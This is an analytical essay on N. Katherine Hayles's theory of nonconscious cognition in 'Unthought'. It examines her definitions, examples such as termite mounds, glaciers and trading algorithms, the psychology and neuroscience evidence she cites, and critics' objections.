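# N. Katherine Hayles's theory of nonconscious cognition in "Unthought" (2017)

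## From consciousness to cognition: the 2014 essay "Cognition Everywhere"

N. Katherine Hayles is an American literary scholar who writes about science, technology and literature. She trained as a chemist at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Caltech and worked in industrial research before moving to English, in which she took a doctorate in 1977. She later taught at UCLA and Duke. Her best-known book, *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), argued against the idea that a mind is a pattern of information that engineers could transfer from a body to a computer. In her work on nonconscious cognition, she starts instead by asking what remains of mind once consciousness is set aside.

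Hayles argues that most cognition remains when consciousness is taken away. Human brains do a great deal of sorting, inferring and interpreting that people cannot observe in themselves, and other organisms and some machines do comparable work without consciousness. Hayles developed this theory at book length in *Unthought: The Power of the Cognitive Nonconscious* (2017), after publishing a shorter and rougher version in her essay "Cognition Everywhere" (2014).

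### Thinking, cognition and awareness

Hayles distinguishes thinking, cognition and consciousness, which everyday speech runs together. In *Nonconscious Cognitions*, the opening chapter of *Unthought*, she reserves "thinking" for high-level operations such as abstract reasoning, language use, mathematics and musical composition. Someone who works out whether she can afford a bigger flat is thinking. "Cognition" is a wider term that covers all thinking and a great deal else. In the 2014 essay, Hayles uses it for complex modelling and other informational tasks, whether or not consciousness is involved. Catching a ball therefore counts as cognition, because the catcher solves a problem about the ball's flight, even without doing any sums.

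Consciousness has two levels. Core consciousness is an awareness of self and others, which *Nonconscious Cognitions* attributes to many mammals and some sea animals, such as octopuses. A dog that notices a stranger has it. Higher consciousness adds language, abstraction and an autobiographical self, the character at the centre of a person's inner monologue. People use it when they rehearse what they should have said in a meeting.

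Some psychologists use the term "new unconscious" for a broad scanning of the surroundings that happens below focused attention. Hayles's example is a driver who is thinking about a problem when the car in front brakes, and whose attention immediately returns to the road. The driver had been monitoring the traffic all along without focusing on it. Because this scanning communicates easily with consciousness, Hayles groups the two as "modes of awareness".

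Nonconscious cognition never enters consciousness in that way. It occurs at a level of neural processing that introspection cannot reach, although consciousness depends on its results. When someone claps, the brain processes the sight and the sound at different speeds, yet we perceive a single event, and no effort of attention will reveal the adjustment. The driver's case involves the same kind of processing, though Hayles does not use it to make this point. The driver may realise afterwards that she had been half-watching the road, but she will never notice her visual system interpreting a growing patch of red as an approaching car.

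Nonconscious cognition also differs from Freud's unconscious. In a conversation from September 2014, Hayles stressed that her current project concerned nonconscious, not unconscious, cognition (Pötzsch and Hayles 2014). Freud thought that repression hides part of mental life from us, whereas the processes that interest Hayles are not repressed but inaccessible, and no effort can bring them into consciousness. They filter the many signals from the body and the senses, pick out patterns, and settle conflicts between ambiguous bits of information, so that consciousness receives only what matters at the moment.

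### Lem's stream

The essay takes its first model of cognition without consciousness from the novelist Stanisław Lem. It comes from "Information Farming", a section of *Summa Technologiae*, his speculative work on the future of technology, published in Polish in 1964. As Hayles retells it, Lem expected science to run into an "information barrier", a deluge of information that would overwhelm researchers unless they found a way to automate cognition. Lem thought the obvious method, stating each problem in a formal language and calculating, would cope badly with complexity. Even for three bodies that attract one another by gravity, the equations have no general explicit solution. Yet a rabbit chased by a coyote leaps a chasm in an instant, though working out the leap on paper would take many equations and a good deal of time.

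So Lem proposed using natural materials to do the modelling. The process starts with a "diversity generator", such as a fast stream carrying rocks of many sizes. A barrier in the stream, or "sieve", lets through only rocks of a particular size and speed. Further sieves select for other variables until the output matches the system being modelled. Hayles suggests that living cells could serve the same purpose, since they already use many kinds of sieve when they divide, excrete and take in water. She also points to the computer scientist Leonard Adleman, who used strands of DNA to solve a puzzle similar to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities.

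The stream example shows fairly well that cognition doesn't require explicit calculation. It is a weaker example of cognition without a mind, because somebody has to choose the target and set the sieves. The rabbit is a better example, since natural selection set its sieves and nobody chose a target.

Hayles goes on to ask what would justify calling such systems cognitive, and she names four properties:

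- *Evolutionary dynamics.* Some test of fitness selects certain states out of a varied supply, as the sieve selects rocks.
- *Adaptation.* The system changes its behaviour when circumstances press on it. A cell does this to keep its internal conditions steady.
- *Complexity.* The parts act on one another in repeated feedback loops, and the loops produce emergence, meaning results that exceed the sum of the parts and that nobody could predict from them.
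- *Simple constraints.* Each part follows a few rules or instincts, and an intricate pattern comes out of many parts doing so at once.

Hayles moves quickly from this list to the word "cognitive". Systems with these properties can do modelling and other jobs that everyone would call cognitive if a conscious being did them, so she applies the same word when no conscious being is involved. A philosopher who holds that consciousness is part of what makes something a judgement will not accept this. Even someone without that view should be wary of arguing from results alone. A soap film on a wire frame settles into the surface with the smallest area, which is hard for a mathematician to find, yet hardly anyone would credit the film with cognition. Hayles could reply that the film neither evolves nor adapts. But then her argument depends on the four properties, and the comparison with conscious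 beings adds little.

### The termite mound and the glacier

Hayles distinguishes a cognitive system from the physical and chemical events that produce it by what she calls an "intention toward". Termites build a mound by laying down pheromone trails and responding to them according to simple rules. No termite has a plan of the building, but the mound has an "intention toward" protecting and preserving the colony, and that aim cannot be found in the chemistry of the pheromones. She treats the beehive in the same way. Each bee keeps a certain distance from its neighbours and spits wax as it turns in a circle, and the lines of wax press against each other and form hexagons.

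Hayles uses these examples to extend cognition beyond the individual. It may belong to a single organism, arise between several participants, or belong to a system as a whole. She regards this as an important change from the view that all cognition centres on a self.

The phrase is too broad, though. When Hayles applies it to the mound, it means a biological function. When she applies it to the protoself, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's name for the brain's moment-by-moment map of the body's state, it means representation, since the protoself is "toward" the condition of the body. When she applies it to tools, it means the designer's purpose. Hayles does not distinguish these senses, although a heart has a function without representing anything, and a hammer has a purpose only because people gave it one. The aim also seems to belong less to the mound, which is a heap of earth, than to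 the colony that builds and repairs it.

Hayles places material processes, such as the movement of a glacier, below nonconscious cognition. A glacier cannot choose a shady valley over a sunny one, it shows almost no emergence, and anyone who knew the forces at work could calculate its path. Her framework has three tiers: conscious thinking, nonconscious cognition and material processes. In her published conversation with Pötzsch, she pictures it as a pyramid. The modes of awareness are at the top but have the smallest volume, because nonconscious cognition accounts for far more of human behaviour than consciousness does. She adds that the boundaries between the tiers are porous.

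Hayles's weakest reason for excluding the glacier is her appeal to calculation. Three bodies in mutual orbit are as material as a glacier, and the essay has already used them to show where explicit solutions fail. Unpredictability alone cannot make a process cognitive. Her remark about the two valleys is much more promising, because it concerns whether the glacier could have responded differently to its surroundings, and Hayles made choice central in *Unthought*.

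### Why the hammer fails and the trading algorithm passes

The framework is harder to apply to machines, since every tool serves some purpose. Hayles concedes that for technical devices, an "intention toward" is necessary but not sufficient for cognition. People design both hammers and share-trading programs with an intention in mind, but she counts only the programs as cognitive.

Her account of trading algorithms shows why most clearly. By her figures, automated algorithms made about 70 percent of all trades in the financial markets at the time. A fast algorithm can detect a slower one's pending order, buy the stock first, and sell it to the slower one milliseconds later at a slightly higher price. Such an algorithm typically has several strategies and uses the one that yields the best result. Unlike a hammer, it has alternatives to select from and acts on information about its surroundings,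 which consist largely of other programs doing the same.

Hayles argues that cognitive devices use many of the same strategies as organisms. Some produce emergent results from simple rules, which she calls the "termite strategy". Others have sensors to take in their environment and actuators to act on it. Still others evolve. The computer scientist John Koza and colleagues wrote programs that start from a batch of very simple electrical circuits, test how well each one performs, combine the best into a new generation with small variations, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. Some of the resulting circuits were good enough to merit a patent or a paper in a professional journal. In *Nonconscious Cognitions*, Hayles bases the comparison between machines and brains on the functions their processes perform, and allows that the processes themselves may not even be largely similar.

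Koza's circuits fit the four properties closely. The trading algorithm fits them less well. It adapts, and it is in a feedback loop with its rivals, but a program that selects from a menu its programmers wrote has not evolved in any strong sense. Hayles does not make clear whether a device needs all four properties or only some, which matters for simple devices. A thermostat, for example, registers the temperature and does one of two things in response, which is more than a hammer does but much less than a termite colony does.

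### Meaning and interpretation

"Cognition Everywhere" appeared in a *New Literary History* issue on "Interpretation and Its Rivals". In it, Hayles asks literary scholars to drop the assumption that only conscious selves interpret, and to study how people, animals and technical devices interpret alongside one another. She thinks the change would be big enough to count as an "epistemic break", and that it would give the humanities something to offer engineers, architects and computer scientists.

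This is hard to reconcile with the essay's opening. On the first page Hayles writes that for the cognitive nonconscious "meaning has no meaning". A few pages later she ties meaning to core consciousness, where it emerges from the relation between an organism's model of itself and its models of the things it deals with. By the end, she describes the search for meaning as "a pervasive activity among humans, animals, and technical devices".

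Hayles moves from one position to the other through a remark that the physicist Edward Fredkin made casually in a seminar: "The meaning of information is given by the processes that interpret it." The remark matters to her because the standard theory of information leaves meaning out. Claude Shannon defined information as a function of probability, and Warren Weaver said that it had nothing to do with semantic meaning. On Fredkin's view, a string of bits gets its meaning from how it is used. The same string can represent a letter of the alphabet in one program and a shade of grey in another, and it has no further meaning "in itself". Hayles concludes that a medical diagnostic system interprets when it reaches an uncertain verdict on ambiguous data, and that the protoself interprets when it reconciles conflicting signals from the body.

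Distinguishing two senses of "meaning", which Hayles does not do in the essay, would not be enough to save both claims. Nonconscious systems would then lack the meaning that a self finds in its own life and can question, but they would have the meaning that consists in what a process does with information. However, Fredkin explains meaning by interpretation, and Hayles observes at the outset that dictionaries define each of the two words by the other. Without an independent account of what makes a process an interpretation, any device that turns one signal into another seems to qualify. Her 2017 definition, on which cognition "interprets information within contexts that connect it with meaning", still contains both words. In the dialogue *Unthought Meets the Assemblage Brain* (Hayles and Sampson 2018), she borrowed a way out of this circularity from the philosopher John Dewey, who held that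 the meaning of an action lies in its consequences.

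## The brain research behind the theory and how it has held up

Hayles's claim that consciousness depends on a much larger nonconscious cognition is partly a claim about brains, and she supports it from neuroscience and psychology. Hayles, in *Unthought*, gives human nonconscious cognition five main functions and cites a source for each:

- *Building body maps.* Her source is Damasio's work on the protoself.
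- *Making the senses agree.* The neuroscientist David Eagleman describes how the brain adjusts sensory input so that it appears consistent across time and space.
- *Speed.* The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene is her source for the claim that nonconscious processing is much faster than consciousness.
- *Detecting subtle patterns.* For patterns "too complex and subtle for consciousness to discern", she cites a 2007 review by Sid Kouider and Dehaene.
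- *Drawing inferences.* For inferences that influence behaviour and help to set priorities, she cites a 1992 review by three psychologists, Lewicki, Hill and Czyzewska, in *Nonconscious Acquisition of Information*.

All five sources are books or review articles that draw on earlier experiments, some of which have held up much better than others. The second function is the least disputed. In a later conversation, *Creativity and Nonconscious Cognition* (Zournazi and Hayles, 2022), Hayles says the brain can smooth over a mismatch of up to about 100 milliseconds. Sound travels roughly 34 metres in that time, which is why we see and hear a clap across a room as one event, but not a clap at the far end of a football pitch.

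### From body maps to core consciousness

Damasio's theory explains how consciousness could arise from nonconscious processes. Suppose someone picks up a cup of hot tea. Chemical levels in her blood and electrical signals in her nerves already carry information about her body, which her brain assembles into the protoself. Her brain also maps the cup, in the sensory and motor areas she uses to handle it. As she holds the cup, her hand warms and her grip tightens, and the protoself changes with her body. Her brain then forms another map, which represents the cup affecting her body. Damasio calls this step re-representation, and he holds that core consciousness arises only when it happens. Extended consciousness arises when the brain maps these maps again.

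In the 2014 essay, Hayles uses the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's theory of "grounded cognition" to explain how re-representation works. Barsalou argues that people understand things partly by re-enacting earlier perceptions and movements. Brain scans suggest that seeing a cup's handle triggers a simulation of grasping it, and a pianist who recognises a recording of his own playing simulates the movements behind it. Barsalou extends the idea to abstract concepts, which would connect even mathematics to the body.

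Hayles can draw on Damasio's account for a representation that exists below consciousness, but not for calling it "cognition". By her own report, Damasio holds that the protoself has being but neither consciousness nor knowledge.

Hayles also uses Damasio's term "somatic markers" for bodily signals in general. Damasio uses it more narrowly, for a bodily feeling that experience has attached to an option and that steers a person towards or away from it. The best-known evidence for these markers comes from a 1997 study in which Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues had people draw cards from four decks. They reported that people began to avoid the losing decks before they could say why. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with more detailed questions and found that people who chose well could usually say which decks were better. This weakens the case that bodily feelings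 guide choices nonconsciously, but not the case for body maps, since the brain plainly regulates temperature and blood chemistry without anyone's attention.

Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi start from neurons instead. They propose that a group of neurons contributes to consciousness only if its members interact strongly with one another, and with the thalamus and cortex, within a few hundred milliseconds. They measure how far a group stands apart with a "cluster index", which is a ratio:

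CI = (information the neurons share among themselves) ÷ (information the group shares with the rest of the brain)

The top figure is the sum of the neurons' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole group. If four neurons each fire half the time, each has an entropy of 1 bit. If they always fire together, the whole group also has an entropy of only 1 bit, so the neurons share 4 − 1 = 3 bits. If the group shares half a bit with the rest of the brain, its index is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. An index of 1 would mean that the neurons interact as much with the rest of the brain as with each other.

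The example also shows why a high index is not enough for consciousness. Four neurons firing in perfect unison have only two states, all on or all off, so they can distinguish very little. Edelman and Tononi therefore also require the neurons in a conscious cluster to be highly differentiated. Their index identifies candidates for consciousness, but it does not show whether activity outside those clusters interprets anything, so Hayles needs a separate argument that it does.

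### Learning patterns without noticing them

Lewicki's experiments come closest to showing nonconscious cognition. In a 1987 study, students searched for a target on a screen in runs of seven trials. The target's locations on four of the first six trials determined its location on the seventh. The students got faster with practice, and their performance changed as predicted when the experimenters changed the pattern. The experimenters then offered $100 to anyone who could find the pattern, with unlimited time to look. Some students spent many hours on it, but none came up with anything relevant.

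A 1988 study tested members of a psychology department, who knew that it concerned nonconscious cognition and tried hard to work it out. The target's positions came in blocks of five. The first two were unpredictable, and a rule determined the last three. When the experimenters changed the rule, the professors became slower and less accurate. They noticed the decline but blamed it on causes such as threatening subliminal images.

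An experiment by Lewicki and colleagues bears more directly on inference. They showed people films in which only dots marked the limbs of a moving figure. The viewers first learned to associate a personality trait with a particular spacing of the dots on the legs. They then saw films that gave no information about personality, but in which the spacing on the legs was correlated with the spacing on the arms. When shown only the arms, they judged personality by the spacing of the dots, as though they had reasoned from arms to legs to trait. None of them reported noticing that the spacing varied.

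These results would strongly support Hayles if people had learned what the experimenters thought they had learned. But in 1990 Pierre Perruchet and colleagues showed that the rule in the 1988 study made some movements of the target rarer than others, so a participant who had only got used to the common movements would produce the same pattern of response times. The professors' failure to state the rule is then weak evidence of nonconscious learning, because they may never have learned it at all. In 1997 Hendrickx and colleagues largely failed to reproduce the work on hidden links between people's features and their personalities. Lewicki's group replied that the effect was robust.

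Kouider and Dehaene's review can't fill the gap, because it deals with a different problem. They mostly examined studies of masking, in which a word or digit appears so briefly before another image that people cannot report it. They concluded that such a stimulus can still affect how people process shapes, words and even meanings. But the stimuli are simple, and people miss them because they are brief. Lewicki and colleagues studied material in plain view that was supposedly too intricate for consciousness, and they explicitly distinguished this from subliminal exposure. So the phrase "too complex and subtle" in *Unthought* rests much more on Lewicki's work than on the source Hayles cites for it.

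Later reviewers have been cautious about both kinds of evidence. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review of research on decision-making that weak tests of awareness had led psychologists to exaggerate unconscious influences. Liad Mudrik and Leon Deouell reviewed evidence from brain recordings in 2022. They found initial support for unconscious processing of object categories, words and emotional expressions, but no robust evidence that people can unconsciously recognise individual faces or combine the parts of a sentence or scene.

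I would therefore drop the claim that nonconscious cognition is cleverer than conscious thought, at least on this evidence.

The weaker claim, that conscious thought depends on processing people cannot observe, doesn't require the disputed experiments. Hayles's theory can rest on cases like those Lewicki and colleagues point out: nobody can describe the geometry they use to see a shape in three dimensions, and small children follow rules of grammar they cannot explain.

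### The half-second delay

In the 2014 essay, Hayles lists three "costs of consciousness": it edits out the unexpected, it is slow, and it puts the self at the centre of everything. As evidence that it is slow, she cites the physiologist Benjamin Libet, whose experiments she says show that before people indicate they have decided to raise their arms, "the muscle action has already started".

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked students to flex the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. Electrodes recorded the muscle and the "readiness potential", a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain. The main results came from five students, in series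 of 40 movements.

On average the wish came about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, so the reported decision preceded the action. The brain activity came before both. In series where the students said that every movement had been spontaneous, it began to build up about 550 milliseconds before the muscle activity and about 350 before the wish. Hayles's sentence is true only if "indicate" refers to the spoken report, which came seconds later and so does not measure the speed of consciousness. The reported times were also imperfect, since students placed their awareness of moving about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active.

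The correct version of the finding has also been challenged. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) argued that the early build-up may not be a decision. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and in their model a movement occurs when the drift crosses a threshold. Researchers align their recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. Since every recording ends at the threshold, the average rises towards it even without any preparation to move.

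The researchers set the model's parameters from how long people waited before moving, and with those same parameters the model closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They also interrupted people with clicks at random moments and told them to press a button as soon as they heard one. The fastest responses followed a build-up that had begun before the click, even though nobody could have predicted when the click would come. On this account, the brain commits to moving about 150 milliseconds beforehand, close to when people report the urge.

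Schurger and colleagues say their study shows only that this could be the explanation. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, later found that brain activity varied less from trial to trial before self-initiated actions than before instructed ones, which suggests some consistent preparation. Even so, Libet's experiment can no longer support the claim that the brain makes a decision before the person becomes conscious of it.

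Hayles's figures in milliseconds concern perception, so they measure a different interval from the 200 milliseconds between wish and movement in the 1983 study. In the 2022 conversation, she says that nonconscious cognition begins 100 to 200 milliseconds after sensory information arrives, while consciousness takes 500. The larger figure matches a finding by Libet, Wright and colleagues (1979), in *Subjective Referral of the Timing for a Conscious Sensory Experience*, that brain activity may have to continue for up to about half a second before a person consciously feels a touch. People do not notice the delay because they feel the touch as happening roughly when it did.

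To explain how nonconscious signals become conscious, Hayles relies on Dehaene's theory of a "global workspace", a network that makes information available across the brain. She compares a nonconscious signal to a child tugging at a sleeve. If consciousness does not respond, the signal dies out. Dehaene describes conscious access as crossing a threshold. His lecture slides (Dehaene, 2026) present an experiment in which people look for two targets in a rapid stream of letters. They often miss the second target when it follows soon after the first, and their ratings of its visibility cluster at "seen" or "not seen", with few in between.

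Half a second is probably too long as a general figure for the delay before conscious perception. Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene found in 2005 that brain responses to seen and unseen words began to diverge about 270 milliseconds after the word appeared. Hayles's comparison with machines still holds, since the trading algorithms she discusses act within one to five milliseconds. Her comparison within the brain is weaker, because early processing comes before conscious perception in the same sequence, and this does not show that it could perform the functions of consciousness faster.

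A 2025 study by the Cogitate Consortium directly tested the workspace theory against the integrated information theory, which Tononi developed after his work with Edelman. Supporters of both theories agreed on their predictions in advance, and the consortium recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Both theories did badly on important points. The researchers largely failed to find the burst of activity that the workspace theory predicts when an image disappears, and they did not find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain that Tononi's theory predicts. Hayles may have to give up the sleeve-tugging picture, but the results don't count against nonconscious processing, because the images were all clearly visible and the test concerned how consciousness arises.

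### The gorilla, the door and the self

Two well-known experiments support Hayles's claim that consciousness edits out the unexpected. In the first, people count the passes in a film of a basketball game while someone in a gorilla suit walks through it. In the second, a stranger asks a passer-by for directions, two men carry a door between the pair, and a different person takes the stranger's place. Hayles says that "a majority" missed the unexpected event in each case.

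"About half" would be a safer description of how many people miss the gorilla. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris tested 192 observers in 1999, using several versions of the film in which the intruder was either the gorilla or a woman with an umbrella. Across all versions, 46 percent missed the intruder, though in some versions most people missed the gorilla. Hayles is right about the door, but the samples were tiny. Simons and Daniel Levin reported in 1998 that 8 of 15 pedestrians missed the swap in the first experiment and 8 of 12 in the second.

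The basic effect has held up well. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues put a small picture of a gorilla into lung scans, and 20 of 24 radiologists failed to report it. But in a study published in 2025, Makaela Nartker and colleagues tested some 25,000 people online and found that those who denied noticing an unexpected object could still guess its colour, shape or position better than chance. They took this as a sign that many people had seen something and were reluctant to say so.

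Hayles attributes these failures to consciousness's need for a coherent world. Attention is a better explanation. People counting passes by the team in black noticed the black gorilla more often than people watching the team in white, although the gorilla was equally absurd to both groups. Her explanation is also hard to reconcile with her own theory, in which nonconscious cognition filters information to protect consciousness from overload. If it does, it is partly responsible for people's failure to notice the gorilla.

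In the 2022 conversation she goes further and says that nonconscious cognition is more in touch with the world and free of the fabrications of consciousness. Her own source contradicts this, since it describes nonconscious processes that can evidently make things up too. Lewicki and colleagues found biases that people acquire without awareness and that grow stronger over a long series of new cases, even when nothing in those cases supports them.

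No experiment supports the third drawback Hayles attributes to consciousness. She quotes Damasio's remark that consciousness makes imagination "first and foremost about the individual", and concludes that it also encourages humans to overrate their importance and their control over the systems around them, with climate change among the results. The remark is weak support for this conclusion because people can be concerned with themselves without thinking highly of their species, and many conscious people have thought humans unimportant.

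### Science as a set of facts

In his review of the book, *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities* (Electronic Book Review, 2018), Daniel Punday objects that Hayles tends to treat scientific results as facts that the humanities must take into account, and that she neglects how concepts change when they move between disciplines with different rules. His main example is her treatment of a debate between the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell about how far reason pervades everyday skills, such as opening a door without thinking about it. Hayles finds it remarkable that neither cites any experiments. Punday replies that philosophy has always worked by criticising earlier positions and constructing thought experiments. He also sees a tension in the book between treating scientific results as facts and Hayles's argument elsewhere that every description depends on a theory.

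Hayles is right that evidence about automatic behaviour matters to a debate about it, but Punday's objection is stronger than he made it, because scientists were already disputing several of the findings when she used them. Perruchet's criticism of Lewicki was 27 years old when *Unthought* appeared, and Schurger's model had been in print for five. The 2014 essay mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criticism of Libet's design but then treats the delay as established. In his dialogue with Hayles (Hayles and Sampson), Tony Sampson made the related point that she starts from Libet and Damasio, as some "new materialist" theorists do, and that other critics had already contested those theorists' version of neuroscience.

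## The definition of cognition in "Unthought"

On page 22 of *Unthought*, Hayles defines cognition as "a process that interprets information within contexts that connect it with ..." The definition mentions neither brains nor awareness because she counts bacteria, plants and trading programs as cognitive, as well as people. Experiments on people don't cover the nonhuman cases, since they can show only what human brains do without consciousness.

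The word "process" defines cognition as something that happens rather than a trait like a high IQ. A trading program, for example, interprets information only while it runs on a computer, taking in prices and acting on them, and not when it is printed on paper.

"Interprets" is the most important word in the definition. Hayles ties interpretation to choice, so the process must select one of at least two possible responses. In a computer program, the alternatives may be just the two branches of an "if" statement. In a passage that Punday quotes in his Electronic Book Review article, she explains choice as "programmatic decisions among alternative courses of action", not free will.

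"Information" is harder to define because the standard technical sense does not fit. In Shannon's theory, the amount of information depends on how many messages the sender could have chosen. Weaver, in his introduction to the theory, imagines a sender with only two possible messages, the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes". Choosing between them involves one unit of information, however long the Bible is. Hayles told Sampson in their 2018 dialogue (Hayles and Sampson) that her approach needs a very different definition. Choice matters in both theories, but Hayles's cognizer chooses a response to information it receives rather than a message to send.

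The meaning of the information depends on the context. An order to sell a million shares may be routine on a busy day and a sign of trouble on a quiet one. The context also includes the body or machine in which the process takes place. Sugar dissolved in water is food to a bacterium, but not to a sensor that measures a drink's sweetness.

### The glacier and the tree

Hayles again uses the glacier as an example of something that fails the definition, because it cannot choose a shady valley over a sunny plain. The plain would melt it faster, but nothing in the glacier registers this or changes its course in response. Gravity, the slope and the ice determine its path. Since the glacier makes no choice, it does not interpret anything and so is not cognitive.

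A tree that turns its leaves to the light meets Hayles's definition of cognition. When light falls more strongly on one side of a shoot, the cells there register it. A growth hormone gathers on the darker side and makes the cells there lengthen, so the shoot bends towards the light. The shoot could have bent another way or stayed straight, and its response depended on information about the light. The context is the life of an organism that makes its food from sunlight. Hayles says that the tree carries out behaviour programmed into its genes, and that this is enough to count as choice.

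She uses this test to divide the world into cognizers and noncognizers. Humans, all other living things and many technical systems are cognizers, while material processes and inanimate objects are not. This division replaces the more familiar one between humans and everything else. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, Hayles (2019) describes cognition as a spectrum, with plants near the bottom and humans, other primates and some other mammals near the top. Noncognizers can be powerful, as a glacier is when it flattens a village, but Hayles argues that cognizers can direct and use material forces, and can change what they do when conditions change.

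### Knowledge without a brain

William James wrote that cognition is a function of consciousness. Hayles takes her alternative from cognitive biology, a field that Brian Goodwin named in 1977 and that the Slovak scientist Ladislav Kováč developed. Kováč argues that even a single-celled organism must have some knowledge of its surroundings to stay alive. Each niche in the environment poses a problem, and an organism that survives there carries the solution in its structure and behaviour, which Kováč calls "embodied knowledge". He also describes a mutation as a belief. A mutant bacterium's survival depends on a guess about the environment, and if it survives, its descendants inherit the guess as knowledge.

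Hayles also cites Pamela Lyon and Jonathan Opie, who wrote in 2007 that bacteria combine signals from several senses, make decisions under uncertainty, communicate (sometimes deceptively) and coordinate their behaviour. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles until it faces a random new direction, and sets off again. When food is becoming more concentrated, it tumbles less often, so it drifts towards the food. To do this, it has to compare the present concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago.

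Embodied knowledge alone does not meet Hayles's definition. A polar bear's thick fur solves the problem of cold, so Kováč could call it knowledge of the Arctic, but the fur does not select a response to anything, whereas the bacterium does when it swims. Kováč therefore helps Hayles show that knowledge does not require a brain, but her case for cognition in simple organisms depends on behaviour like the kind Lyon and Opie describe.

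Plants are more controversial. In 2006 Eric Brenner and colleagues proposed a field of "plant neurobiology", arguing that signalling in plants strongly parallels signalling in animal nervous systems. Thirty-six plant scientists replied that there was no evidence of neurons, synapses or a brain in plants. The journalist Michael Pollan pointed out that Brenner's group had never claimed there was. Many botanists were wary of the subject because of *The Secret Life of Plants*, a popular 1973 book that, in Hayles's words, made "extraordinary claims with little evidence". She is cautious about the newer work too, and describes the 2006 article as a polemical manifesto as well as a review.

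Her own claim about plants is more modest. She calls them cognitive, and in 2019 only "minimally cognitive". The thirty-six scientists' objection does not affect this claim, because her definition does not require neurons. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's *Are Plants Cognitive* defends plants as cognitive agents partly on the grounds that they anticipate, learn and remember, whereas Hayles needs to show only that a plant selects a response.

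But Hayles's language is open to criticism. *Understanding Plant Abilities without Animal Metaphors*, from Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions, lists phrases that botanists have borrowed from animal life, such as "plant synapses" and "plants that cry for help". "Choice" and "belief" are also borrowed. They are harmless if they describe only selection among responses, but readers may easily read more into them.

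### Why machines resemble the nonconscious

Hayles thinks that computers resemble human nonconscious cognition much more closely than they resemble conscious reasoning, although people often compare them with the latter. Computers share the speed, pattern detection and inference that she attributes to nonconscious cognition, and some monitor their own condition through reports from their subsystems. People also design them to protect consciousness from overload, as nonconscious cognition does.

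She also wants to avoid comparing computers with consciousness because that would seem to endorse the "cognitivist" view, which she rejects. On this view, the conscious mind works by manipulating symbols according to formal rules, as a computer does. Hayles accepts that people do this in mathematics but doubts that most conscious thought works that way, and she thinks there is little experimental evidence that it does. She quotes Walter Freeman and Rafael Núñez, who wrote that "neurons do not perform Boolean algebra", the true-or-false logic of digital circuits.

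Hayles sees a likeness of function between organisms and machines. A person may sense that something is wrong with a stranger's story, and a bank's computer may flag an odd payment. Both have picked out a suspicious pattern, the person through the chemistry of living cells and the computer through calculations in silicon. Hayles thinks the physical process still matters, because context is part of her definition and a bank's computer has no body to protect. She disagrees here with some earlier theorists, who concluded from such cases that the process does not matter as long as the result is the same. Beyond the similar results, she finds that organisms and machines both build complex interpretations out of many layers of simple choices.

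However, machines do not always function more like human nonconscious cognition than like conscious thought. Hayles mentions that computers now beat people at chess, which most people play with much conscious effort. But strong players also recognise many positions at a glance, so a chess program may resemble both kinds of human cognition. Her comparison works best for machines that monitor and filter, such as traffic sensors and spam filters.

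### A market as a cognitive assemblage

Hayles's cognizers rarely work alone. She calls an arrangement of people and machines a cognitive assemblage when they interpret information as it passes between them. Members join and leave, and the assemblage also includes things that interpret nothing, such as cables and electricity. *Cognitive Assemblages* (Hayles, 2016) describes cognition as both what the parts have in common and what connects them. In *Unthought*, she adds that an assemblage's sensors, actuators and cognitive processes give it a precise structure, so it is not an "amorphous blob".

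Her main financial example is high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell within milliseconds. Romén Reyes-Pechl, who reviewed the book for the British Society for Literature and Science, found that chapter too compressed for newcomers. To take a simple case, suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares. Its manager makes that decision over several days, considering the fund's future payments. A program splits the sale into thousands of small orders to avoid pushing the price down. Another firm's algorithm detects a pattern in the orders, infers that a large seller is active, and sells before the price can fall. Other algorithms detect the drop and respond. At one of the firms, a risk officer sees a line dip on her screen and decides whether to switch the firm's program off.

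Each cognizer here interprets different information in a different context. The manager deals with pensions, the algorithms with orders, and the risk officer with losses. None interprets the whole episode, yet the final price depends on all their choices.

It is less clear that the market itself interprets anything. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices bring together knowledge that no single person has, and Hayles could use this to treat the market as a cognizer. But unlike the market, firms gain or lose by the price, so it is hard to see how the price could mean anything to the market itself. The safer reading is that cognition is spread among the members of an assemblage, whose connections shape what each can do.

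Hayles describes a "temporal gap between human and technical cognition", in which the algorithms draw inferences and act before anyone could step in. She calls their power in this gap "punctuated agency". Because the algorithms respond mostly to one another, she compares their collective behaviour to a swarm's. She concludes that regulation could not solve the problems they cause, because finance now depends too deeply on this self-organising system.

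Punday calls this "unnecessarily pessimistic" and points out that Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton both proposed taxing high-frequency trading in 2016. A campaign proposal is weak evidence that such a tax would work, but France had already introduced a tax on some high-frequency orders in 2012, and Italy in 2013, so regulation was at least possible. Punday is also right in principle. Legislators do not have to act within a millisecond, because they can change the costs and rules under which the algorithms choose, or in Hayles's terms, the context.

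### Is the definition circular?

In 2014, Hayles noticed that dictionaries define "interpretation" and "meaning" in terms of each other. Her own definition of cognition risks the same circularity. Unless she can explain at least one of the two words independently of the other, "cognition" is just a name for making sense of things, without an explanation of what that involves.

The book allows interpretation to be explained without mentioning meaning, since to interpret information is to select one response over others because of it. Kováč's idea of survival as a solved problem can then explain meaning in living things. A chemical means food to a bacterium because swimming towards it usually helps the bacterium stay alive.

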